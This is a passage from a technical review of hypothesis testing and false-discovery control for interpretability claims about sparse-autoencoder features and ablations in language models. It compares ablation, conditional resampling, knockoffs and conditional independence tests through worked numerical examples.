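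Each discovery here is a layer. A significant result means that the layer's single-token features, taken together, do more damage than the controls, but it doesn't identify which features do. In the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, 101 features share one p-value. To report individual features at a stated FDR, the study would have to test each one across passages, as Khera does across prompts. The layers are also tested on the same text, so their p-values are dependent. Many of the p-values are far too small for this to matter, but it could matter for the several that lie between 0.01 and 0.05.

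The choice of control matters too, because removing any vector that points towards a word's embedding might lower that word's logit, whatever the feature does in the model. The study therefore repeated the comparison in nine layers, using controls with the most similar directions available. The difference remained significant in eight of them. But in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average change was −1.908 for single-token features and −1.318 for these controls. The controls, which aren't single-token features, thus showed about 69% of the effect, even though their directions were a rather poor match.

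### Requiring a minimum effect

All 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B are significant with GemmaScope features, but the median drop in a word's logit is only 0.0024, which would reduce a 30% probability to 29.95%. The median drop in Llama-3.1-8B would reduce it to about 23%. Gemma-2-2B's late layers show larger effects, with an average change of −0.262 in the last quarter of layers, but the p-values alone would not reveal the difference.

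The remedy is to replace the null hypothesis "the average effect is zero" with a minimum-effect null, "the average effect is at most δ", where δ is the smallest effect worth reporting. In the e-process, the researcher subtracts δ from each drop before betting. With δ = 0.1, the eight drops from the IOI example give a total of 2.06 instead of 2.95. With δ = 0.3, which is their average, the total is 0.95, so there is no evidence against the null.

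The closer the minimum effect δ is to the real effect, the more prompts a researcher needs. Asiaee copied the activations of 13 IOI heads from the original prompt into a run on an altered one, which restored 97.2% of the logit difference on average. Establishing that the average was at least 90% took 102 prompts, and at least 95% took 357. A cruder method that ignores how little the scores vary needed 1,875 prompts for the 90% claim. So a minimum-effect test can require fairly few prompts when the effect is large and consistent.

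Someone still has to choose δ, preferably before seeing the results. It could be a fraction of the whole behaviour, such as 1% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the IOI task (about 0.036), or the effect of matched random features. In the single-token study, ablation changes the logit by more than 0.1 on average for 58% of the features for numbers, 38% of those for function words and only 13% of those for content nouns. These estimates have no error rate attached, but they suggest that even a modest δ would exclude most of the content-noun features.

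Clipping can push a feature's average effect below the minimum. A feature that lowers the logit difference by 5 on one prompt in 100, and does nothing on the rest, has an average effect of 0.05. Clipping at 1 reduces that average to 0.01. A researcher who cares about rare but large effects should rescale the drops instead of clipping them, although evidence will then build up more slowly.

### Choosing candidates and testing them on the same prompts

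Suppose an SAE has 24,576 features and none of them affects the behaviour. A researcher ablates them all on 200 prompts, keeps the 89 with the smallest p-values, and applies Benjamini-Hochberg to those 89. The largest of their p-values will be about 89/24,576, or 0.0036. The procedure compares that value with 0.05, so it reports all 89 features as discoveries, and all of them are false. The 5% in Khera's result depends on having chosen the 89 candidates without using their effects on the test prompts.

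Data splitting avoids this. The researcher chooses candidates on one set of prompts and tests them on another, and can then correct for 89 tests instead of 24,576. Guo and colleagues selected features using 7,063 prompts and kept 1,755 for evaluation. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses 60% of its text to train the SAE, 20% to score features and 20% for the final test.

Guo and colleagues also compared ways to choose the candidates. For every model and task in the comparison, the features they picked by gradient-estimated effect, up to ten per task, had larger ablation effects on held-out prompts than features picked by correlation, rank tests or the coefficients of a linear probe.

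Alternatively, the researcher can use e-BH and test on all the prompts. She can choose candidates from the same data however she likes, as long as she sets K to 24,576 and never uses a prompt to decide the bet on that prompt. She needn't ablate the features she drops, because giving them an e-value of zero can't create a false discovery. A list of six then requires e-values of at least 81,920 instead of 297. Because e-values multiply across prompts, the number of prompts needed would only rise from 43 to about 84 at the growth rate in the eight-prompt example.

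Neither approach helps if the prompts are near-copies of each other. IOI prompts are templates with different names filled in, and a random split puts the same templates on both sides. If 400 prompts come from ten templates and a feature's effect depends mainly on the template, the researcher has closer to ten observations than 400. Wang and Ramdas give an e-value for non-negative scores that is valid however the observations depend on each other. It is the average score divided by the largest average the null hypothesis allows. But if the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the null allows an average of 0.1, this e-value can never exceed 10. Writing more templates and splitting by template would be more useful.

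### The choice of replacement value

Error control can't determine which ablation to use. *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds to repeated sequences. Setting one attention head to zero reduced the feature's activity by 57%, while setting the head to its mean raised it by 7%. This is a small study of one layer, though the disagreement appeared in all three SAEs its author trained. With more prompts, both effects could become highly significant, and the researcher would still not know whether the head drives the feature.

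Asiaee makes the choice of replacement part of the claim. In one experiment, a compressed version of a small digit classifier had 256 units in one layer instead of 512. The two networks agreed 98.4% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of having its value swapped for its value on another image, but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. A claim that the compressed network is faithful therefore means little unless it specifies the swap rate.

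To avoid relying on one kind of replacement, a researcher can run a separate e-process for each kind and use the smallest total. If the feature has no effect under at least one kind, the smallest total can't exceed the total for that kind, so its expected value is still at most 1. A large smallest total is therefore evidence of an effect under every replacement tested. The attention head in the LessWrong post would fail this test, because mean-ablating it moved the feature in the opposite direction.

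## Which null hypothesis an attribution should test

Khera's comparison of ablation with knockoffs was unfair partly because the two methods tested different null hypotheses. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) advise more generally against swapping importance methods, or benchmarking them against each other, unless the methods share a definition of an irrelevant feature. Researchers who study network internals use at least four such definitions.

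### Four null hypotheses

Let Xⱼ be the feature under test, X₋ⱼ all the other features, Y the label in the dataset and f(X) the network's output.

| Name | What it means for the feature to be irrelevant |
|---|---|
| Label null | Y is conditionally independent of Xⱼ given X₋ⱼ |
| Output null | f(X) is conditionally independent of Xⱼ given X₋ⱼ |
| Resampling null | Conditional resampling of Xⱼ leaves the distribution of the output unchanged |
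| Ablation null | Replacing Xⱼ has an average effect of zero, or of at most a chosen size δ |

Enkhbayar tested the label null, Teneggi and Sulam a version of the output null, and Khera the ablation null.

Resampling a feature Xⱼ is informative only within a single prompt, when the output with Xⱼ at its real value is compared with the outputs after redrawing it. A perfect conditional sampler preserves the joint distribution of Xⱼ and the other features. Outputs pooled over many prompts therefore have the same distribution before and after resampling, even if Xⱼ is the only feature the network uses.

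The output null is that the output is independent of Xⱼ given the other features, and the resampling null is that redrawing Xⱼ with those features fixed never changes the output. The two are equivalent whenever the features fully determine the output. With the other features fixed, the output is then a function of Xⱼ alone, and it can be independent of Xⱼ only if it is constant over all the values Xⱼ can take, so redrawing Xⱼ never changes it. The ablation null is different because zero, mean and resample ablation can insert values that never occur alongside the other activations.

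Raskutti and colleagues also define a stricter kind of irrelevance, in which the output doesn't depend on Xⱼ at any value, realistic or not. A feature irrelevant in this sense satisfies the output, resampling and ablation nulls, but it may still violate the label null, because a network can fail to use information that helps predict the label.

### Two features with a correlation of 0.99

Suppose A and B are standard normal features with a correlation of 0.99, and the network's output equals A.

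Given B, A is normal with mean 0.99B and variance 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. Conditional resampling replaces A with a new draw from that distribution. The difference between the old and new values has variance 2 × 0.0199, so the mean squared change in the output is about 0.04. Resample ablation instead takes A from an unrelated prompt. The old and new values are then independent, each with variance 1, so the mean squared change is 2. Replacing B has no effect on the output with either method.

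Both methods therefore distinguish A from B, but their measures of A's importance differ by a factor of 50. If the researcher sets δ at a mean square of 0.1, A matters under resample ablation but not under conditional resampling. Resample ablation measures how much the network relies on A, while conditional resampling measures how much A adds to what B already provides, which is very little.

The average signed change in the output is zero in both cases because A's old and new values have the same mean. A researcher who tested that average would conclude that A has no effect. She needs to test either the size of the change or an output with a built-in direction, such as the logit difference in favour of the correct name.

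Testing the label null can attribute the network's behaviour to the wrong feature. Suppose the true label equals feature B, and the network approximates it using only feature A. Given B, A adds no information about the label, so the label null is true for A and false for B. A perfect test of this null would select B, which the network never uses, and omit A, the only feature it uses.

Near-copies also reduce the power of the conditional test. If the label is A plus independent noise with variance 1, about 13 prompts are enough to detect the simple association between A and the label with 80% power at the 5% level. Detecting the association that remains after conditioning on B takes about 400.

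Now suppose there are two more features, C and D, both independent of A and B. C helps predict the label, but the network never reads it. The network reads D but not D′, an exact copy of D. The output is A + D and the label is A + C + D.

| Feature | Read by the network? | Label null | Output null | Mean square change, conditional resampling | Mean square change, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
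| A | yes | false | false | 0.04 | 2 |
| B | no | true | true | 0 | 0 |
| C | no | false | true | 0 | 0 |
| D | yes | true | true | 0 | 2 |

A label test selects C, although deleting C would not affect the network. All the conditional tests miss D, however much data they use, because D′ determines the value of D and conditional resampling therefore always returns the original value. Leaving out D is reasonable if the goal is a short list of variables for predicting the label, since D′ would do just as well, but it is a mistake in an account of how this network works.

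Ablating one copy also misses its role when the network reads both copies and either is enough, as with the backup heads in the IOI circuit.

### The objection that the output null is always false

Burns and colleagues object to using conditional independence as the null hypothesis for a network's output. A dense network computes its output from all of its inputs, so changing any input changes the output, however slightly. The null is therefore false for every feature. With no true nulls there can be no false discoveries, so the FDR is zero even if a researcher reports all 32,768 features of an SAE.

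The objection is largely right, though there are exceptions such as exact duplicates. Low power doesn't offer much protection, because the output contains no noise. If the output equals A + 0.001B, a linear regression on a handful of prompts recovers the 0.001 exactly, and the test counts B as a discovery. A real network has thousands of features and is far from linear in them, so small effects are harder to find, but the guarantee is just as empty. The label null avoids the problem because nobody computes the labels from the activations.

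Burns and colleagues instead use a distributional null in their Interpretability Randomization Test, which compares the real output with outputs after a feature is replaced by draws from Q. On the film reviews, a perfect Q would have made this null true even of "terrible". No feature would then have counted as important, although every feature did under the earlier definition. The effects the test detects depend on the choice of Q, so in practice it is an ablation with a carefully chosen replacement value.

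Another reply is to test one input at a time, as Teneggi and colleagues do with SHAP-XRT. If the researcher holds all the other features at their real values, the null is false whenever redrawing the feature changes the output, so the original objection still applies. The test also has very little power here. On each prompt, A's real value is a draw from its distribution given B, so a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects on only about 5% of prompts, those where A is unusually high given B.

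Holding fewer features fixed can instead make a feature appear important when the network never reads it. If she leaves A free and fixes B at 1, the output's distribution changes from mean 0 and variance 1 to mean 0.99 and variance 0.02, even though the network never reads B. Whether B appears important therefore depends entirely on whether A is also fixed.

Teneggi and Sulam condition on about 20 concepts instead of the network's whole internal vector. Nineteen concept scores don't determine the output, so the output null can be true for the twentieth, and FDR control is meaningful again. As with Enkhbayar's 512 features, however, B will pass the test easily if A isn't on the list. Teneggi and Sulam prove a related result, that a linear classifier's scores can vary with a concept even when its weights are orthogonal to the concept's direction. This can happen because the classifier's scores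 and the concept's scores are computed from the same vector, whose coordinates can be correlated.

A coarser measure of prediction can also make the null true for some features that carry information. *Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021) tests whether the best possible predictor does worse without the feature. Conditional independence implies that it doesn't. The converse holds for cross-entropy loss, which scores the predicted probabilities, but not for the error rate. A feature that raises the probability of a positive review from 70% to 90% doesn't change the best guess, so the error rate stays the same. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that sequential tests comparing a model's predictions on real and redrawn values also have a null hypothesis broader than conditional independence, which includes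 some features that carry information.

The most direct reply is to require a minimum effect. The hypothesis "Ablating this feature changes the output by at most δ" can be true or false even in a dense network, and a paired test can easily test it. Adapting the CRT or the knockoff filter in the same way is much harder, because their proofs require the real values and the copies to be exchangeable, which holds when the association is exactly zero but not when it is merely small. The deterministic-output objection is therefore a reason to prefer ablation with a stated δ when the outcome is the network's output.

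### The same dispute over Shapley values

Researchers who explain predictions through a model's inputs have argued for years about how to draw the features that are not held fixed. Teneggi and colleagues define Shapley values by drawing these features from their conditional distribution given the fixed ones. Other researchers draw them without regard to the fixed ones, an approach that is usually called marginal or interventional and corresponds to resample ablation.

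Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal draws. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. We can set each input to any value, however those quantities are related in the outside world, so setting one should not change the distribution of the others. In their example, two binary features are always equal and are 1 half the time, and the model outputs the first. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Conditional Shapley values give each feature 0.25 of this, whereas marginal values give all 0.5 to the first feature and nothing to the second, which the model ignores.

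Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend conditional draws. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The fine-tuned network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks. The zero would mislead someone checking for discrimination, because a network can infer a person's sex from other columns. It would still be useful for studying the mechanism, since it shows that the network had stopped depending on the sex column itself.

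Frye and colleagues' other main experiment shows the harm unrealistic combinations can do. Each data point had 20 noisy readings of one hidden value, and in the outliers the first five readings showed the opposite value. A detector classified every point correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give those five readings the largest Shapley values. Marginal Shapley values didn't do this for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, because mixing readings from different points created new outliers. Conditional values had far fewer errors, but they were calculated using the known distribution that generated the data, and nobody knows that distribution for SAE features.

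Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that marginal and conditional Shapley values suit different uses. In one experiment, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and each applicant could change up to ten features to their average values, starting with those that had the highest Shapley values. Following the marginal values lowered the predicted risk much more than following the conditional values. In the other experiment, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional values identified more of those 40 genes than marginal values did.

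The loan result is less surprising than it looks, because the measure of success involves setting a feature to its average. That is an intervention, so the measure favours marginal values from the start. The model was also a logistic regression, which can't behave strangely on unusual combinations of features the way a deep network can. The experiment therefore doesn't test Frye and colleagues' main worry.

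*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) divides the uses in much the same way, with marginal values for debugging and finding mechanisms, and conditional values for predictive importance. Most claims about circuits are claims about mechanisms, so marginal values suit them.

Shapley values only partly parallel hypothesis tests. If the output equals D and D′ is a perfect copy of D, marginal Shapley values give all the credit to D, and conditional Shapley values split it equally. A conditional independence test credits neither feature, because each is redundant given the other. The conditional methods differ because conditional Shapley values include cases where the other feature is not held fixed, while the test always holds it fixed.

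### How often association and intervention agree

The choice of null hypothesis would matter less if features associated with a behaviour nearly always affected it too. Several studies from 2026 compare features' association with a behaviour to their effect on it.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tests SAE features from four layers of two small Pythia models. It assigns each feature the next word most over-represented when the feature is active, then takes the 150 features per layer where this over-representation is strongest. A feature passes the ablation test if removing it makes its assigned word harder to predict, and this effect exceeds the effect on other words by at least 1.96 standard errors. Of the 405 features with enough data, 45% passed, with rates from 24% to 58% across the four layers. Among control features with similar activity but a different top word, 0.5%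 passed.

Strong enrichment is thus a good reason to test a feature, but more than half of these features failed the test. The test may have missed some real effects. To check, the study also ablated directions that the model's gradients linked to each word. In the two layers of the larger model, ablating these directions often had the wrong effect, so they couldn't validate the test there. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of them, while 40% of the enriched features and none of the controls passed. If the test were equally sensitive to real features, about 44% of the enriched features would have a specific effect (0.40/0.90). Real features may have weaker effects than these directions, in which case the true share would be higher.

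The results also depended on the type of intervention. Switching a feature on where it is normally silent had the expected effect for 65% of the features, and 70% passed this test, the ablation test or both. Someone who tested only ablation would have dismissed the roughly one quarter of features that had the expected effect only when switched on.

Guo and colleagues prove that better association scores can't close the gap between association and the effect of an intervention. Natural prompts vary the activations in only some directions. Two networks can therefore give identical outputs on every natural prompt but respond differently when a researcher pushes the activations in a direction the prompts never vary. Any score based only on natural activations and outputs, including a CRT p-value, is the same for both networks. In their evaluation, each group of comparable prompts contained at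 most 11 prompts, whose activations can vary in at most ten directions. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. More prompts would cover more directions, so that proportion depends on their sample and isn't a fixed property of the models.

They also measured the gap in four models. For features chosen by their association scores, the median effect of steering, estimated from gradients, was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the effect implied by a regression of the output on the feature. When they set single features to zero, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, and the regression in 17–35%. The regression scored low partly because it used only the feature's activation on the final word of the prompt. Many features were active only on earlier words, so the regression predicted no change for them, which counted as wrong.

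One prompt illustrates the difference. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature with the strongest association score barely changed that probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the fact for its contrast, so it shows that this can happen but not that it is typical.

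In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one on a toy network that compresses 32 inputs into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal then matched each of the 22 inputs to the SAE feature with the most similar direction. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features never fired when their input was present, so ablating them had no effect. Only one of the 17 passed the usual similarity threshold of 0.90, although Bal presents the 77% as a failure rate among features that pass it. In a rerun that counted only matches above the threshold, 3 of 18 features were inert in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one. In GPT-2 small, with a threshold of 0.5, one out of seven was inert.

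These rates concern the similarity of directions, not the association between activations. A feature that never fires would also fail a test of association, so Bal's counts don't measure how often association and ablation disagree.

Bal's more useful finding is that two interventions on the same feature can have completely different effects. The toy network sometimes stores two inputs along one direction with opposite signs, and the SAE learns a single feature for both. SAE feature activations can't be negative, so the feature fires for only one of the inputs. Ablating it has no effect on the other input's output. But in all five such pairs, forcing the feature to a negative value raised that output by 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the remaining outputs on average.

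### Matching the null to the use

Someone building a monitor wants features that carry information about the input, whether or not the network uses them. The label null suits this purpose, and the natural check is accuracy on new prompts. She should still look for groups of nearly identical features, because a conditional test may not reject the null for any feature in a group even when the monitor needs one of them.

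For a claim about mechanism, the ablation null with a minimum effect is better, provided the researcher states the replacement value and tries more than one. In the two-feature example, 0.04 and 2 are both correct measurements, but a researcher who claims that the network relies on A should report the 2, since the 0.04 is small only because of a feature the network doesn't read.

A researcher who plans to edit the model should test that edit at the strength she intends to use. Guo and colleagues found that gradient estimates closely matched the effects of small steering steps. When a feature was steered to its highest observed activation, the estimates still gave the right direction for nearly all features. At five times that strength, they were off by more than half for most features. Bal's pairs also show that an ablation can't replace a test of steering.

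An audit for discrimination tests whether the output depends on a protected attribute, either directly or through other features. Raskutti and colleagues point out that demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, means that the prediction is independent of the attribute. This criterion doesn't condition on any other feature, so neither a conditional test nor an ablation of the attribute's own feature can establish it.

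When two nulls seem reasonable, an experiment could decide between them. A researcher could build a network with a known mechanism, run a conditional test and a minimum-effect ablation test on the same candidate features at the same target FDR, and score each test's list of selected features by its success at the intended task on new prompts. Chen and colleagues did something close to this for the inputs of linear models. None of the three 2026 studies of SAE features ran the CRT or knockoffs, so they don't show how often a conditional test with error control would have selected the features that ablation supports.

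## What happens when the conditional distribution is wrong

Unlike a test of ablation effects, a conditional test requires a model of how each feature varies with the others, whichever null hypothesis it uses. The case for conditional resampling therefore depends on how accurate that model has to be.

In the film-review example, the sampler used the true probabilities for the exclamation-mark feature, 0.6 with praise and 0.2 without, so the copies' average matched the real count of 52 positive reviews with the feature on. Suppose the sampler uses 0.55 and 0.25 instead, as a model that pulls its estimates towards the average might. The copies then average 49, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so a real count of 52 is unremarkable. But with 4,000 reviews in the same proportions, the real count is 1,040 and the copies average 980, with a standard deviation of about 22. The p-value is about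 0.003, although the feature is still irrelevant.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Shah and Peters (2019) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no useful test can avoid this problem by doing without a model of the features. Let X be the feature under test, Y the response and Z the other features, all continuous. If a test has a false positive rate of at most 5% for every distribution in which X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, its power is at most 5% against every alternative, at any sample size, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

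To see why, suppose X and Y have any joint distribution with Z in which they are dependent given Z. We can round X to a few digits and write those digits into Z from the thirtieth decimal place onwards. This barely changes Z, but the rounded X can now be recovered from Z's exact value. If we then replace X with its rounded value plus a little independent noise, X provides no information about Y beyond what Z provides, so the null hypothesis is true. Because the new data are almost identical to the old, a test that rejects more than 5% of the time on the original distribution will also do so on the new one, where every rejection is a false positive. The full proof also covers tests that are sensitive to tiny changes, by considering many places to hide the digits and showing that at least one works.

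*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which X and Y each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of Z plus separate noise. X and Y look strongly related to each other and unrelated to Z, but they are independent given Z.

Plain independence is easier to test, because shuffling one variable gives a valid test with no assumptions. If Z takes only a few values, the researcher can shuffle within each value. But with hundreds of SAE features, nearly every prompt has its own combination of activations, so there are no groups to shuffle within.

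Most tests in practical use have a weaker guarantee. For each null distribution, the false positive rate eventually falls to 5% or less with enough data, but how much is enough depends on the distribution. The t-test for a mean has only this guarantee, and it still detects any nonzero mean given enough data. Sutherland (2026) proves in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that every conditional independence test with this guarantee fails to detect some dependent distributions, rejecting barely more than 5% of the time however much data the researcher collects. Two published claims to the contrary relied on faulty proofs.

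The weaker guarantee still allows some power. Sutherland constructs a randomized test from a measure Δ of conditional dependence, which runs from 0 to 1, and a threshold δ that the researcher picks. At the 5% level, the test's power approaches 0.05 + 0.95 × Δ/δ, or 1 if Δ is at least δ. With δ = 0.1, the test would detect a dependence of 0.02 about 24% of the time and a dependence of 0.001 only about 6%.

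Neither result applies when the researcher knows the distribution of X given Z, so the CRT can be both valid and powerful in that case.

In real activations, information is unlikely to be hidden in the thirtieth decimal place, so the impossibility theorem doesn't explain why conditional tests often fail in practice. He et al. trace the failures to errors in estimated averages. They study a popular test that predicts X and Y from Z and checks whether the two sets of residuals are dependent. If both predictions are wrong at the same values of Z, the residuals move together even when X and Y are conditionally independent. In one simulation, the false positive rate was 21% when the predictions and the dependence under test involved the same coordinate of Z, and 10% when they involved different ones.

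If the researcher fits the predictions once and keeps adding test data, this test will eventually reject a true null hypothesis almost every time. More training data helps. The false positive rate rose sharply at some settings of the test with 200 training points, but stayed under control at all of them with 1,000. Choosing the settings that appeared most powerful tended to select those with high false positive rates, because shared prediction errors look like a signal.

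Shah and Peters propose a test with milder requirements, the generalised covariance measure. It multiplies the two residuals on each row, much like the distilled CRT, and checks whether the average product is zero. A good estimate of one variable's average given Z can make up for a mediocre estimate of the other's, because only the product of their mean squared errors has to be well below 1/n. With 4,096 rows and variables scaled to a variance of 1, two equally good estimates would each need a mean squared error well below 1/64. The test doesn't need the whole conditional distribution, so exact zeros and long tails do less harm. But it can miss a dependence that is positive at some values of Z and negative at others, because the products may average to zero.

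A researcher therefore has to assume something about the conditional distribution, though she can choose what. The CRT and the knockoff filter require the strongest assumption, that the entire distribution is known.

### How much an error can raise the false discovery rate

Barber and colleagues measure the quality of a knockoff by how easily someone with all the data could tell it from the real feature. On each row i, let P be the true distribution of feature j given the other features, and Q the distribution that the researcher assumed. The empirical divergence for feature j is

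KLⱼ = Σᵢ log [P(Xᵢⱼ) Q(X̃ᵢⱼ) / (Q(Xᵢⱼ) P(X̃ᵢⱼ))].

The ratio in the brackets is the probability of the observed pair of values divided by the probability of the same pair swapped. If P and Q are equal, every term is log 1 = 0. If the terms add up to ε, the observed arrangement is e^ε times as likely as the swapped one, and the coin flip that decides the sign of Wⱼ can be biased by the same factor.

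For any ε of zero or more, Barber and colleagues prove that the FDR of knockoff+ is at most

q × e^ε + P(KLⱼ > ε for at least one null feature j).

With q = 0.1, and assuming that no null feature's divergence exceeds ε, the bound gives:

| ε | Largest probability that a null W is positive | Upper bound on the FDR | FDR that some procedure can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
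| 0.1 | 52.5% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 16.5% | 13.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 27.2% | 16.3% |

The last column comes from a lower bound. If a feature's divergence is almost certain to be at least ε, then for some response and selection procedure, the FDR is exactly q when Q is correct but at least q × (2 − e^−ε) when the true distribution is P. The procedure isn't a knockoff filter, so the problem isn't specific to knockoffs. For small ε the two bounds nearly agree, so no guarantee covering every procedure could be much better. For large ε they are far apart, because the lower bound never exceeds 2q.

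The divergence is a sum over rows, so small errors accumulate. An average of 0.001 per row over the 4,096 sentences in Enkhbayar's study comes to about 4.1. The upper bound is then 0.1 × e^4.1, or about 6, which is useless because a proportion can't exceed 1. Choosing a smaller ε doesn't help, because the divergence would then very probably exceed it. A small mistake is enough to produce an average of 0.001. For example, a sampler might use 0.585 for the probability that a feature is on given the others, when the true probability is 0.6.

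Barber and colleagues also show how accurate Q has to be. Suppose that, with the other features fixed, the ratio P/Q never differs by more than a factor of e^δ between two values of feature j. Then, with probability at least 1 − 1/p, every divergence is at most

nδ²/2 + 2δ√(n log p).

For 4,096 sentences and 512 features, keeping this below 0.5 requires a δ of about 0.0015, so the relative probabilities of any two values would have to be accurate to about 0.15%.

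*The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) shows that the CRT's false positive rate is at most α plus a total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and assumed distributions give to any event involving the whole column of n values, and it grows with n. If a feature is on with probability 0.6 on each of 4,096 rows and the sampler uses 0.59, the distance is about 0.49, so a test at the 5% level is only guaranteed a false positive rate of at most 54%.

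Berrett and colleagues prove that a worst-case statistic and cut-off reach this bound when there are many copies. Here, the worst statistic is the number of rows on which the feature is on. It ignores Y, but it would still reject about 37% of the time at the 5% level, because the real column has more such rows than most of the copies do. A study of sentiment would instead use a statistic that measures the relation with Y, which may be much less sensitive to the same error.

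The conditional permutation test is a variant of the conditional randomization test (CRT) that avoids errors in how often the feature is on. It reorders the feature's real values instead of drawing new ones, favouring orders that fit the other features, so every copy has the feature on exactly as often as the real data. The test remains valid even if the model of the feature gets its overall distribution wrong, as long as it is right about how the odds between any two values change with the other features. In the worst case, the test's false positive rate rises no more than the CRT's, and in simulations it was often far lower. The test could suit SAE features, since the copies would keep the right number of zeros.

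Fan, Gao and Lv (2023), in *ARK*, give a more lenient analysis that compares the values of knockoffs instead of their distributions. They pair the approximate knockoffs with perfect ones that take similar values. The researcher never needs to construct the perfect set. If the paired values are close enough, the importance statistics are close too, and the FDR is at most q in the limit of large samples. The researcher can also estimate the feature distribution from the data she tests on, whereas Barber and colleagues require separate data.

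One of their examples has independent features from a t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution when its degrees of freedom ν are few. The researcher wrongly assumes normality. For the earlier bound to approach q, ν² must be much larger than n × min(n, p), so the tails must get closer to normal as the sample grows. In *ARK*, ν² must be much larger than s⁴(log p)^(4+4/γ), where s is a sparsity parameter and γ lies between 0 and 1, and this condition doesn't become stricter merely because n grows. But for 4,096 sentences and 512 features, ν must be much larger than about 1,450 under the first condition, and much larger than a value of at least 1,500 under the second. These figures are rough because both conditions leave out constants, but *ARK*'s condition has no obvious advantage at this size.

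### SAE activations and a normal fit

A normal distribution describes an SAE feature poorly. If a feature equals 1 on 5% of sentences and 0 on the rest, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives a negative value 41% of the time and never exactly zero. It reaches 1 about once in 150,000 draws, compared with once in 20 sentences for the feature. Real features also vary in strength when active, which stretches the upper tail further.

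The divergence for this mismatch is infinite because the normal distribution gives zero probability to the value that the feature takes most often. The worst-case bounds therefore don't limit the FDR. The FDR could still be acceptable if W doesn't depend on the difference between the real feature and its knockoff.

In *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove that normal knockoffs can control the FDR for some statistics even when the features are not normal. Normal knockoffs have the same means and covariances as the features. If W also uses only means and covariances, as correlations and some linear regression coefficients do, the FDR is at most q in the limit of large samples, under certain conditions. They test this on HIV mutations, which are categorical and so not normal. With samples of 200 and a target of 20%, the FDR was near or below the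 target in almost all cases. For one drug, it was between 9% and 17.4%, depending on the statistic. For statistics that use more than means and covariances, they conjecture that the knockoffs must also match more of the features' distribution. Enkhbayar's logistic lasso is one of these, because its coefficients depend on more than the covariances.

Matching covariances is not enough for every response, even when the statistic is linear. Suppose A is a normal feature with mean zero, and B and the label each equal A² plus independent noise. Once A is known, B adds no information about the label. But A and B are uncorrelated, so they are independent under a fitted normal distribution, and B's knockoff is pure noise. B correlates strongly with the label and its knockoff doesn't, so with enough data B will score higher than its knockoff almost every time.

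In simulations, a wrong distribution can push the FDR far above its target. In *Knockoffs for the Mass*, Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) drew 30 features from a mixture of three normal distributions. Ten features affected a binary label, ten were irrelevant but correlated with the first ten, and ten were irrelevant and independent. With a target of 20%, the FDR over 40 repetitions was 18.23% for knockoffs from a fitted mixture and 55.65% for knockoffs from a single fitted normal. The overall covariance matrix did not reflect the correlations within each component, so the single normal fit treated the features as almost independent. The knockoffs of the correlated irrelevant features then had importance scores near zero, and the filter selected the originals.

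Barber and colleagues also cite simulations with heavy-tailed features in which matching means and covariances failed to control the FDR. SAE features have long tails, and their distribution may well resemble a mixture too, since some features fire together in one kind of text and not in another. The simulations didn't use SAE activations, so we can't infer from them how large the inflation would be there. But if irrelevant features get a positive W more than half the time, that could explain much of Enkhbayar's data. With a 65% chance of a positive W, 512 irrelevant features would give about 333 positive values, and Enkhbayar found 332.

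### Checking the sampler

The swap condition involves only features and knockoffs, so a researcher can test it without using the response. She places each row's features and knockoffs side by side, swaps a random half of the features with their knockoffs on some rows, and trains a classifier to tell which rows she swapped. If the knockoffs are valid, no classifier can beat chance on new rows.

Checking knockoffs by swapping all the features at once can miss invalid ones. Shuffled rows of the data matrix, for example, would pass, because swapping two independent rows doesn't change their joint distribution. They fail when only half the features are swapped, since this breaks the correlations within each row.

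*Deep Knockoffs* (2018) trains a neural network to generate knockoffs and includes several diagnostics for them. One diagnostic, which compares covariances, detected knockoffs made with the wrong correlation parameter. For SAE features, however, Gaussian knockoffs could pass a covariance check because they match covariances by design. A classifier would easily distinguish them from the real features, because they lack the exact zeros that SAE features often have.

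A sampler can fail a swap test even when the FDR is not too high, because the importance statistic may not depend on the zeros. It can also pass because the test had too little power. An error of 0.001 per row is hard to find among hundreds of features without knowing what kind of error to look for. The researcher is more likely to find it if she checks the sampler on far more unlabelled sentences than she will use in the study. She should also check the filter's power because, as Gimenez and colleagues note, exact copies of the features would satisfy the swap condition but lead to no discoveries.

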